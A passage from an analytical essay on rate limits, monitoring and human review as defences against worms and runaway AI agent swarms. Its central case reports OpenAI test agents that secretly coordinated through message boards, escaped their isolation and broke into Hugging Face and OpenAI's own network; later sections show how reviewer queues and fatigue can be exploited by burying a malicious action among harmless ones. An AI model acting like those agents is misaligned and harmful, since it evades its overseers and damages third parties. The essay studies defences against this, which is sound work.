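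This revealed dozens of attacks. One lasted about six weeks, and a few had succeeded. According to Javed and Paxson, a detector that judged each remote machine separately would have missed all of them. About half of the large attacks also hit other sites, and on average about 70% of the machines involved appeared at more than one site during the same period. Organisations could therefore detect more attacks by sharing what they see, especially attacks too sparse to stand out at any one site.

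Once the detector has found an attack, someone has to work out who took part. Javed and Paxson checked whether each remote machine had logged in successfully before, and compared its pattern of attempts with those of the other machines. Past logins are less useful for identifying AI agents, because a company may create thousands of new agents in a day, none of which will have a login history.

An operator can make all new identities share a single limit until each has built up a record. An attacker could still use up the shared limit and lock out genuine newcomers, so the operator would need another way to admit them, such as having an established customer vouch for them. The newcomer's activity should then count toward that customer's limit, or the attacker could use one trusted account to admit all the others.

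## Whether people can use the time gained

A rate limit can give people an extra hour, but someone still has to notice the problem and act within that hour. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The published accounts of the break-in are detailed enough to check whether a rate limit would have helped.

### One action every 22 seconds

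The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face thinks the agents wanted the answers to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they mostly wanted to learn how the test awarded points.

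Hugging Face's replay of the incident, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, contains 17,613 actions. The company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That is about 388,000 seconds, or one action every 22 seconds on average. The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

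| Day | Actions | Average time between actions |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| Monday 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 45 seconds |

Saturday was nearly seven times as busy as Friday. Each day presumably had shorter bursts, and a single action could be a script that did many things.

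The count is also incomplete because Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on one outside computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base. The agents' messages suggest a faster pace. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files from the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July, or about one every six seconds.

The recovered actions average about 25 per agent for 700 agents over four and a half days. Some agents certainly did more than others. For example, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. But most agents were probably very slow.

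### Which limits would have applied

Most of the limits described so far would never have taken effect. Williamson's throttle allows one new connection a second, and the strictest default in Microsoft's toolkit allows five actions a second. Even a limit of ten actions a minute for all 700 agents together would have been nearly twice Saturday's average, so it would only have smoothed the bursts.

According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), the agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to go from their first foothold to full control of a server. They spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to a passage of the timeline quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. A limit would have had to slow them about twelvefold for the security team to cut them off before they controlled a server. Given their pace on Saturday,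 such a limit would have allowed the whole group about one action every two minutes. A fivefold slowdown would have moved the takeover of the server from Saturday evening to Sunday afternoon, still during the weekend.

A limit of one attempt every two minutes might not have slowed the agents that much. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, notes that most of their attempts made no progress, and an agent that has to wait between attempts may choose them more carefully.

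Someone would also have had to count the group's actions together. OpenAI ran all of the agents and could have done this, but it didn't know they were cooperating. Hugging Face could count only what reached its own systems, where the agents had 14 working credentials that users had accidentally made public. A limit on each credential would have let the group act at up to 14 times that limit.

A cap on how many new machines one credential can reach would probably have done more. On Saturday night, an old configuration mistake let the agents use one stolen credential to get administrator access to several groups of servers. On Sunday, noze reports, they reached 181 devices on the company's internal network. At five new machines an hour, reaching all 181 would have taken 36 hours. But the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets related to the test, and a cap of five new datasets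 an hour would have let them open all five at once.

### Six weeks of warnings

One limit would almost certainly have taken effect before the attack. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the internal OpenAI service through which they were exchanging messages. A cap on requests to that service might have prevented the outage and shown that something was wrong. But the outage itself was a warning, and it wasn't the first. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

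| Date | What happened | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents | None |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and the internet | The leaders of July's response didn't understand how significant this was |
| 4 July | Agents' traffic caused an outage | Staff opened a security incident the next day and rebuilt the service by 8 July |
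| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | Tests continued |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test runs |

OpenAI had about six weeks to act between late May and the break-in on 11 July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. This is fairly strong evidence that time alone isn't enough. A rate limit might have doubled that time, but the people who had seen the message board would still have had to tell the people who could stop the tests.

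Hugging Face lost less time, but for a similar reason. Its security software detected suspicious activity and, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, connected the signals but didn't alert the staff on call. SANS, a security training organisation, says that each of the agents' first probes was too minor for anyone to have escalated it.

The security team seems to have discovered the intrusion on the Monday, and the last recorded action came after it had cut the agents' network access. (Tech Trenches dates the containment to 16 July, but that is the day Hugging Face announced the intrusion.) The attack was already shrinking by then. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on Sunday, for reasons they couldn't determine. Cutting the access protected only Hugging Face, and the agents that were still running spent the next six days breaking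 into OpenAI's own network.

Both companies have since tried to react faster. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

If both rules had been in force that Saturday and an alert had gone out at the agents' first foothold, the agents would have taken about 160 actions in the next 30 minutes at the day's average pace. They would still have been more than four hours away from controlling a server, so no rate limit would have been necessary. Getting the alert that early is the difficult part. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which uses software to read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a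 day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident.

After stopping the agents, the company also has to find out which credentials they took. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A team that relied on that search would have left the rest working, much as Grafana Labs did when it missed one credential. Hugging Face used AI to go through the logs in hours instead of days, but it first lost time because commercial models refused to process material from a real attack, and it had to switch to an openly available model on its own computers.

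### How much slower an intruder would have to be

Lorica describes an intrusion into a company, investigated by Unit 42, in which an attacker using AI did in less than ten hours what investigators estimated would take human operators about two weeks. If two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, the attacker was more than eight times as fast as people. If it means 14 full days, the attacker was more than 33 times as fast. Lorica also mentions a case observed by Google in which an attacker went from one compromised cloud resource to running a mass credential theft campaign in under six hours.

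These speeds are too fast if the defenders take longer to react than the intruder needs. A limit would have to slow the intruder by a factor equal to the defenders' reaction time divided by the intruder's time. The TanStack and Grafana Labs figures are from the incidents described earlier.

| Case | Time the intruder needed | Time until the defenders reacted | Slowdown needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | 6 minutes to publish 84 malicious versions | About 20 minutes until outsiders noticed | More than 3 times |
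| Grafana Labs | 6 hours from first misuse to copying repositories | 60 hours from first misuse to suspending credentials | 10 times |
| Hugging Face | 4 hours 53 minutes to control a server | About 60 hours until staff cut off access | 12 times |

These three well-documented cases don't show how long a typical organisation takes, since companies that never notice an intrusion don't publish a timeline of it. Still, the slowdowns needed aren't absurdly large. If the company in Unit 42's case had also needed 60 hours, a limit would have had to slow the intruder at least sixfold. Even the lower estimate of the intruder's speed advantage over people is larger than that, so slowing it to human speed would have been roughly enough.

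But slowing everything an intruder does tenfold is much harder than slowing new connections tenfold. The victim doesn't control the intruder's agents, so it has to put the limits in its own servers, accounts and software, where they also apply to its staff. Reducing the reaction time from 60 hours to six would have the same effect on the ratio as slowing the intruder tenfold. Lorica recommends measuring the time from detection to containment, and deciding in advance which steps software may take by itself and which ones the security team can take without asking. A company that needs three people to approve canceling a credential may act too late even if it understands the attack perfectly.

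### When actions arrive faster than people can judge them

The delay discussed so far gives people time to notice a single attack. Many companies instead ask a person to approve an agent's risky actions one at a time, which creates a queue.

Suppose a group of agents proposes 100 risky actions an hour and one reviewer spends a minute on each. The reviewer gets through 60 an hour, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour. At the end of an eight-hour shift, 320 actions are waiting, and the newest has more than five hours of reviews ahead of it.

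Now suppose that each action takes effect after 30 minutes unless the reviewer cancels it, like the delayed deletions described earlier. An action proposed t hours into the shift has 40t others ahead of it, which take 40t/60 hours to review. This wait reaches 30 minutes when t is 45 minutes. From then on, if the reviewer works through the queue in order, every action takes effect before anyone has looked at it. In general,

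time until the delay stops helping = T × μ / (λ − μ)

where T is the delay, λ is the number of actions arriving per hour and μ is the number that the reviewer can judge per hour. Doubling the delay to an hour means that it stops helping after 90 minutes instead of 45. The reviewer would do better to skip actions that have already taken effect, but 40% of them would still go through unseen.

A throttle in front of the reviewer doesn't necessarily help either. If it releases 50 actions an hour while the agents keep proposing 100, the reviewer can keep up, but another 50 actions an hour pile up in the throttle. The backlog stops growing only if the agents propose less. One way to do this is to make each agent wait for an answer before it proposes anything else, which holds the agents to the reviewer's pace, as a rate limit was supposed to do. With 100 agents, no more than 100 actions can then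 be waiting, and each agent gets an answer about every 100 minutes.

The limit also has to be well below what the reviewer can manage, because actions don't arrive evenly. If arrivals and review times vary at random, the standard formulas for a queue with one reviewer are

average time to a decision = 1 / (μ − λ)

share that takes longer than T = e^(−(μ − λ)T)

For a reviewer who can judge 60 actions an hour and a delay of 30 minutes, they give:

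| Actions arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Share that takes effect before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | Almost none |
| 48 | 5 minutes | 0.2% |
| 54 | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 57 | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 59 | 1 hour | 61% |

Raising the rate from 48 actions an hour to 57 would make the share of actions that go through unreviewed about ninety times as large, even though 57 is still below 60. An operator who sees a reviewer coping easily with 48 might not expect this.

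At Saturday's pace, the Hugging Face intrusion alone would have needed more than five such reviewers around the clock, even if none of the site's legitimate activity had needed review. The record they review may also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, some of the commands shown differed from those the agent had run. The differences were small, but a person approving commands from the transcript could not have seen them. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

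### Approving by habit

The queue formulas assume that the reviewer's sixtieth decision is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores what happens if it isn't. In this model, software gives each of an agent's actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews, and after that

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews − C))

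A reviewer with a capacity C of 25 is right half the time at the fiftieth review and catches only one dangerous action in five from the sixty-fifth review onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, two thirds of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The collection is deliberately difficult and includes disguised commands and harmless ones that look alarming.

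| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was worse than sending about two thirds of them. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of harmless actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval.

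Turan assumed the formula for fatigue instead of deriving it from observations of people, and says the results follow from it. The 40%, for instance, comes from multiplying the number of reviews over capacity by two, because each one accounts for two percentage points. Since 88% of 50 is 44, the malicious action is the 45th review, which is 20 over the capacity of 25. Turan also measured how much reviewers disagree about what is risky, but those reviewers were language models playing three characters. The study shows that more review could make a system less safe, but not how many reviews a real person can do before this happens.

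The model also ignores time. Reliability depends only on how many actions the reviewer has seen, so slowing the agents down would not change it in the model. Real reviewers take breaks and sleep. If they recover, 125 reviews spread over a week should go much better than 125 in two hours, and a rate limit would help for a reason separate from the queue. An experiment with real reviewers could measure how quickly they recover. If they stop paying attention mostly because the requests are so similar, rest may not help much, and sending them fewer requests would be better.

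Some evidence suggests that this second problem is real. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) reports that experience with deployed agents suggests people soon start accepting permission requests without understanding them. It also cites older research which found that users click through the large majority of the security warnings they see. The paper did not measure the habit itself, and a browser warning is not quite the same as a request to delete a database. But the habit probably forms because most requests are acceptable. In the paper's collection of 4,897 actions by security-testing agents, 7.7% went beyond what the user had allowed, so a reviewer would have approved about 12 actions for each one refused. The tasks were designed to tempt the agents, and the share would presumably be much lower in ordinary work.

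Caldwell and colleagues suggest putting a language model in front of the agent, because it doesn't get tired. They scored eight models from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. The best scored 0.66, while their reference point for agreement between human experts was 0.78. A model like this could shorten the queue by handling the clear cases, but it would still miss some violations that an attentive expert would catch.

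### The dispute over machine speed

In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects many security companies' claims that AI attacks move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. Automated attacks have been normal for decades. The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, so it would have grown sixfold in the average gap between two actions in the Hugging Face log. Hutchins writes that language models are among the slowest ways to automate anything, and that most criminals haven't adopted them because they can already buy better tools.

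Hutchins also describes Emotet, which infected 1.6 million systems without exploiting software flaws. It sent e-mails from its victims' accounts to their contacts, and later versions replied to messages that the victims hadn't answered. Worms were therefore choosing targets from contact lists well before AI agents could. He concludes that companies should rely on preventive defences, which stop even the fastest attacks and need no AI.

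The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports him. Tech Trenches reports the company's own assessment that the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could have found them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that the speed was new but the remedies (narrow permissions and short-lived credentials) were already known. But OpenAI says the agents got in through previously unknown flaws. No patch existed for those, so prevention could have limited how far the agents got but probably could not have kept them out.

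SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* takes the opposing view. OpenAI likewise calls for safeguards that work at the speed of the agents, and it aims eventually to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. In practice the two sides overlap. SC Media's article urges prevention, with companies using AI to find the flaws in their own systems before attackers do. In Townsend (2026), *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time*, Steve Wallin of IBM argues that faster attacks make both prevention and recovery more urgent.

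For rate limits, the disagreement is about which factor in R = vpD to reduce. Prevention lowers p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and if p falls far enough, defenders have plenty of time without a rate limit. An always-on rate limit fits Hutchins's approach fairly well because it works without anyone recognising an attack. He would presumably object to relying on one to give people time when the money could have gone into fixing vulnerabilities.

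Automatic response shortens the reaction time, D. Against the OpenClaw agents, a limit of one new contact a minute gives defenders about a minute and a half to respond. That is too little time for a person who first has to read an alert, but software can cut off an agent in well under a second, as it did in Metere's experiment. A company that requires a human decision therefore needs far stricter limits than one that lets software act first.

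In the Hugging Face case, the agents took nearly five hours to gain control of a server, and a person could have cut them off in that time if the alert had reached them. Software was essential for noticing the attack among everything else happening on the site, but there was time to phone someone and let them decide whether to stop it. Slammer infected almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes, which left too little time to wait for a person's decision.

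To speed up the decision more cheaply, SANS recommends leaving fake accounts, credentials and servers where an intruder will find them. These slow the intruder down, as La Brea tried to do with worms. Their alarms are also unusually reliable, because no member of staff has a reason to use a fake credential. A company could let software act on these alarms immediately and reserve the 30 minutes of human checking for alarms that might be false.

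## What rate limits cost in useful work

A rate limit that slows a runaway agent also slows agents doing legitimate work. It can also make software fail when a service refuses a request, and a false alarm can cut off an innocent user completely. It makes sense to measure these effects separately, because a few seconds' delay rarely matters, but one refused request can ruin an hour's work.

### Replaying real traffic through the virus throttle

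In early tests, Williamson's virus throttle hardly interfered with useful work. According to Ahmad (2017), the first test used five months of web browsing by five researchers. The researchers who later had the throttle on their own computers didn't complain, though desktop computers are an easy case.

Weaver and colleagues tried a harder one by replaying their 72 minutes of traffic from the Berkeley laboratory through the throttle. They were slightly generous, letting each machine keep eight familiar addresses instead of five. Out of about 6,000 machines, eight had a queue of 15 or more requests at some point, which means a wait of 15 seconds or more:

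| Machine | Longest queue |
|---|---|
| Three name servers | 11,395, 8,772 and 3,416 |
| Mail server | 23 |
| Computer making bursts of name lookups | 19 |
| Three computers browsing the web | 18, 17 and 15 |

A name server finds the numerical address that belongs to a name such as example.com, often by asking other name servers across the internet. With the throttle releasing one request a second, the last of 11,395 requests would wait more than three hours. But the throttle would have cut off all three name servers as soon as 100 requests were waiting, and the computers that relied on them would have been unable to find most websites. The mail server and the web users would only have noticed a delay.

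Weaver and colleagues conclude that the throttle rarely causes trouble if the operator exempts such servers. However, the throttle can't stop a worm that spreads through the exempt servers.

Jung, Schechter and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, found much more delay in two recordings from an internet provider. The throttle needlessly slowed 84 of 404 machines (21%) in a recording of about ten hours and 59 of 451 (13%) in one of about an hour, roughly 160 and 100 times the share in the Berkeley data. Part of the gap arises because Jung and colleagues counted a machine as slowed when more than five requests were waiting, rather than 15. Many web pages at the time also loaded images from ten or more servers, so opening a single page could put a machine over that threshold.

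Their alternative was a limit that loosens for machines whose connections succeed. Each machine starts with ten credits, uses one for each connection to a new machine, and gets two back if the connection succeeds. A busy, healthy machine gains credits faster than it uses them, while a worm that guesses addresses soon runs out. A machine can't save up many credits, because any balance above ten shrinks by up to a third each second. They combined this limit with a detector that cuts off a machine after too many failed connections.

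| Both recordings together | Virus throttle | Credits and failure detector |
|---|---|---|
| Machines slowed needlessly | 143 of 855 | 0 |
| Innocent machines cut off | 0 | 6 |
| Infected machines caught | 5 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

(The table leaves out file-sharing programs, which behave somewhat like worms. The throttle flagged five machines running them and the detector flagged 17.)

The credits got rid of the delays, but the detector raised false alarms on six machines. Three were sending e-mail, probably retrying messages that had failed earlier. The other three were being used to browse the web when a distant network went down.

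Jung and colleagues realised that an attacker could cause such false alarms deliberately with a web page full of images from addresses that never respond. They proposed letting the user lift the block by solving a puzzle that proves a person is present. An AI agent could set off the same false alarm by loading such a page, and there may be nobody around to solve the puzzle.

### Limiting only what looks suspicious

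A limit disrupts less useful work if it mostly applies to suspicious activity. Skipping name lookups is one sign of a worm, because people and ordinary programs usually reach a machine by its name, while a worm that guesses numerical addresses has no name to look up. Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005), in *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms*, compared several kinds of limit on real traffic and recorded attacks from a large network. Limits based on name lookups had "substantially lower error rates" than those based on other features of the traffic. Whyte, Kranakis and van Oorschot (2005), in *DNS-based Detection of Scanning Worms in an Enterprise Network*, also report few false alarms, and their detector could notice a worm after a single attempt.

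Ahmad notes that legitimate software sometimes uses numerical addresses too, and a fixed threshold counts it as suspicious. For AI agents, the bigger problem is that the limit would protect against very little, because an infected agent that follows links or writes to the people in its owner's address book looks up names just as a healthy one does.

Experience with name servers also suggests that what a rate limit counts can matter more than how strict it is. Vixie (2012), in *question for DNS being attacked*, describes years of ordinary rate limiting on one of the root name servers, which sit at the top of the internet's naming system. The limiting had a "barely-tolerable" problem with false alarms, which slowed legitimate applications. The method that replaced it also considers the answer each request would receive, which helps separate friendly traffic from hostile. This is one operator's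 account without figures, but it fits the earlier argument for counting what an agent's calls do.

A limit on a whole machine makes legitimate programs wait behind the worm, and Ahmad reports long delays once worm traffic had filled the throttle's queue. *Containment of Network Worms via Per-Process Rate-Limiting* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2008) instead gives each running program its own limit. The software rates every program from 0 to 1 on how much it behaves like a worm, using 15 signs such as contacting many new machines or arranging to start automatically with Windows, and sets stricter limits for programs with higher ratings.

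A program shares its rating with any programs it starts, and the software keeps a record of the rarer signs, so a worm can't hide by doing one suspicious thing at a time. Zeng and colleagues report fewer false alarms than with one limit for the whole machine. Coding agents would be difficult to rate this way because they install software and start new programs all day. Every command counts as a program the agent started, so one suspicious command would slow everything else the agent does.

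In *Enterprise Security*, McDaniel, Sen and colleagues learned which machines each computer normally contacts and limited only its contacts with other machines. Using eleven weeks of traffic from 150 machines at a large company, they concluded that a fairly relaxed limit of this kind could contain worms without significantly disturbing normal work. A new AI agent has no history of normal contacts, although the job it does may have one.

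### Blocking suspects briefly

False alarms do less damage if the blocks they trigger end automatically. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) proposes to "assume guilty before proven innocent", much as health authorities treated people with possible symptoms of SARS. Its system blocks a machine as soon as it looks suspicious, if possible only for the type of traffic that caused the alarm. It releases the machine after a short, fixed time, whether or not anyone has inspected it.

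If a healthy machine causes λ false alarms per hour while it is free, and each block lasts T hours, then

share of healthy machines blocked at any moment = λT / (1 + λT)

Suppose the detector wrongly suspects each machine about once a day. With ten-minute blocks, 0.7% of healthy machines are blocked at any moment. If each blocked machine had to wait eight hours for somebody to inspect it, the share would be 25%. Short blocks therefore let the operator use a much more sensitive detector.

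By the same formula, if the detector notices an infected machine after an average of one minute, a ten-minute block keeps it off the network for ten minutes out of every eleven. This slows the worm about elevenfold with very little disruption to everyone else. Like a throttle, the block doesn't stop the worm by itself, because infected machines always return to the network, but it gives people more time to find and clean them.

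Zou and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that the outbreak changes little during one block. That is reasonable for Code Red once the blocks have slowed it, but not for the OpenClaw agents from the earlier sections, with their 63% success chance. At one new contact a second, each would infect about 38 others in the minute before its first block. For agents that spread this easily, brief quarantine would have to start within a second or two.

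### How long a task takes under a limit

A token bucket allows at most B + rt actions in t seconds, so a task that needs n actions takes at least

(n − B) / r seconds

The best-documented swarm to try this on is Cursor's, which made about 10 million tool calls in a week while writing a web browser. The initial burst B hardly matters for such a long job, so the refill rate and the number of buckets decide almost everything:

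| Limit | Shortest possible time for 10 million calls |
|---|---|
| One shared bucket, 100 a second | 28 hours |
| One shared bucket, 10 a second | 12 days |
| One shared bucket, 1 a second | 116 days |
| One shared bucket, 10 a minute | 1.9 years |
| 2,000 separate buckets, 10 a minute each | 8 hours |
| 500 separate buckets, 10 a minute each | 33 hours |
| 500 separate buckets, 1 a minute each | 14 days |

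A shared limit of 100 actions a second, the default in Microsoft's toolkit, would have been well above the swarm's average rate. A limit of ten a minute, which would have protected Summer Yue's inbox, would have stretched the swarm's week of work to almost two years if all the agents had shared it. If the same limit had applied to each agent separately, it would hardly have slowed the work.

The figures for separate buckets assume that the agents share the work evenly. If they don't, the busiest agent determines how long the job takes. Suppose one coordinator had to make 1% of the calls, or 100,000. At ten a minute it would need almost seven days, so a limit that looks harmless on average could have delayed the whole project. An operator can avoid this by giving coordinators a larger allowance, but coordinators can also do the most harm if they are infected.

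Real tasks take longer than the formula's minimum because a full bucket gains nothing while the agents wait for a model or for each other, and the swarm can't recover that lost allowance later. Agents can save time by doing more with each call, for example by running one script instead of fifty commands. The limit then slows useful work less but also gives less protection, unless it counts what the script does.

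AI companies' own rate limits already slow useful work. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) uses defaults of 50 requests and 80,000 tokens of text a minute for Anthropic's models. If 11 agents share one account and make 50 requests each, the request limit means the whole job takes at least ten minutes. If each agent also uses 500,000 tokens, the top of the paper's range for a coding session, the token limit raises that to at least 68 minutes. Large customers usually have higher limits, and a big swarm couldn't run without them.

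### When agents can't cope with a refusal

Agyemang and colleagues became interested in the problem on 15 April 2026, when they ran 11 Claude Code agents at once on a single API key. Three crashed partway through, after using about 45,000 tokens each, and the researchers lost about 15 minutes. At $15 per million tokens, the highest price they list, the wasted tokens would have cost about two dollars, so the lost time probably mattered more.

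The crashes are weaker evidence against rate limits because something else may have caused them. Two agents lost their connection and one received a server error, but a service sends a different message when a customer exceeds a limit. All 11 agents went through one proxy, which may have been overloaded. Agyemang and colleagues think that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all the crashes, but they don't report testing this.

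They then built HiveMind, a program that sits between the agents and the AI company. It holds requests back until there is room for them, and if a request fails, it waits and tries again. The agent only notices that the answer takes longer. They tested it with simple simulated agents and a simulated service:

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with it |
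|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| 11, with random errors added | 60 | 73% | 18% |
| 20, with random errors added | 20 | 100% | 10% |

The simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the test's design nearly guaranteed the 100% failure rates. Agents that can retry on their own would presumably do better. The results with HiveMind also vary by chance, since in the test with 11 agents, two failed in one run and none in another.

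With HiveMind's automatic retries switched off, seven of the 11 agents failed. With only a cap on simultaneous requests, nine failed, though Agyemang and colleagues had expected the cap alone to be enough. They prefer to have one program handle retries for all agents, because agents refused at the same moment may all retry together and exceed the limit again.

For much the same reason, Williamson chose to delay connections instead of refusing them. A crash can destroy even more work for an agent than for an office program, because it may erase an understanding of the task that the agent spent an hour building. HiveMind itself added less than three milliseconds per request in tests with real models on local computers. In an early run, one of ten agents failed when the server disconnected, so Agyemang and colleagues made HiveMind retry after that error too. No agent failed in later runs, with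 or without HiveMind, because the local servers queued the requests themselves. Agyemang and colleagues have not yet tested HiveMind with large groups of agents on a commercial service.

### Why a working swarm looks like a worm

The virus throttle interfered little with normal work because an office computer in 2002 contacted few new machines. Jung and colleagues note that the throttle has to treat any machine that keeps contacting more than one new machine a second as a worm, including mail servers and web crawlers, the programs search engines use to visit huge numbers of pages. A swarm of agents doing research on the web is essentially a crawler, so the throttle would treat it as a worm too.

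Suppose 300 sub-agents run on one computer and each opens a new website every 15 seconds, about the pace at which search agents send queries. Together they make 20 new contacts a second, and the throttle cuts the computer off after about five seconds. The throttle stopped Twycross and Williamson's test worm, which ran at the same speed, after 5.4 seconds, and it cannot distinguish the sub-agents' traffic from the worm's.

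Moving the limit to a gateway that handles all of a company's agents makes this worse if the limit counts the gateway as a single machine. The gateway then resembles the Berkeley name servers, which had by far the longest queues because they contacted other machines on everyone's behalf. To avoid this, the limit would have to count each agent or owner behind the gateway separately.

Limits based on credits or name lookups have the opposite problem. They would not slow a research swarm, because the websites it visits have names and mostly respond, but they would also miss an infected agent that works through a contact list.

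One remaining difference is that a newly infected agent starts contacting others, whereas a website doesn't start visiting other websites because an agent has read it. To use this difference, a defender has to observe the machines or agents at both ends of a connection. A company can do that among its own agents, but not across the whole internet.

### Work that would have waited anyway

Slowing an agent loses little useful work if its output would otherwise have sat in a queue. Richardson (2026), in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*, argues that software teams are often in this position. Coding agents write code faster than people can understand it, so teams end up using programs that no one on the team understands, a problem he calls "cognitive debt". He thinks teams wrongly treat the agents' speed as a given when they could decide to go slower, for instance by accepting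 a change only once someone on the team understands it.

He thinks the right speed depends on the part of the program. Agents can work quickly on routine code that is easy to test and has little effect on the rest of the program, but should slow down for the central logic, unusual designs and code that many other parts depend on. Going too fast can even reduce output, because fewer changes reach users when agents produce more than the team's automated testing and release system can process.

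Limiting agents to the speed at which people can read their work can slow them a great deal. Cursor's swarm of agents peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour in January. If a programmer needs ten minutes to understand each commit, keeping up would take about 167 programmers. A team of five would have to slow the swarm more than thirtyfold.

Richardson, a software design consultant, offers no measurements, and his argument covers only code that people need to understand. He accepts that a throwaway prototype can be written faster than a system that has to last for years. A company might also decide that good tests are enough and that nobody has to read most of the code. Such a company would lose nearly all the benefit of using a swarm if it limited the agents to the speed at which people can read code.

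His argument also supports limiting accepted changes more than it supports limiting tool calls or connections. An agent may read a hundred files and run the tests twenty times before it proposes one good change. Slowing those steps could make the change worse without making it easier to read. But if the reviewer won't look at the change until the next morning, it hardly matters whether the agent takes ten minutes or two hours. An operator could therefore apply strict limits to overnight work and looser ones when someone is waiting.

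### Costs that nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have replayed AI agents' traffic through a throttle, as Weaver and colleagues did with the Berkeley traffic. The public AgentLogs records would be a good place to start. A replay could show how many calls a given limit would delay and for how long, but not how the agents would have reacted to the delays.

How an agent reacts to being slowed may matter more than the delay itself. Heng's shared cap on commands and Chen and colleagues' token budgets did little harm to normal work, but both limited the total amount an agent could do, not its speed. A slowed agent might plan more carefully, or it might look for a way around the limit. The delay could also interfere with other safeguards. If a throttle stretches a 40-minute task to two hours, a one-hour credential expires before the agent finishes, and a person or system has to issue another.

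The rate of false alarms for agents is also unknown, as is the damage each one does. A person whose computer is blocked for ten minutes can make a phone call, but an agent may lose its place in a long task, and other agents that depend on it may stop too. If a thousand agents each had one false alarm a day and lost 15 minutes of work, the total would be 250 agent-hours a day, but the false alarm rate and the 15 minutes are both guesses.

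Rate limits also take work to run. Someone has to decide which agents get a higher allowance, and decide again when their jobs change. At Berkeley, exempting three name servers and a mail server would have solved most of the problem. A company whose agents change jobs every day might need new exemptions every day, and an attacker would benefit from any it forgot to withdraw.
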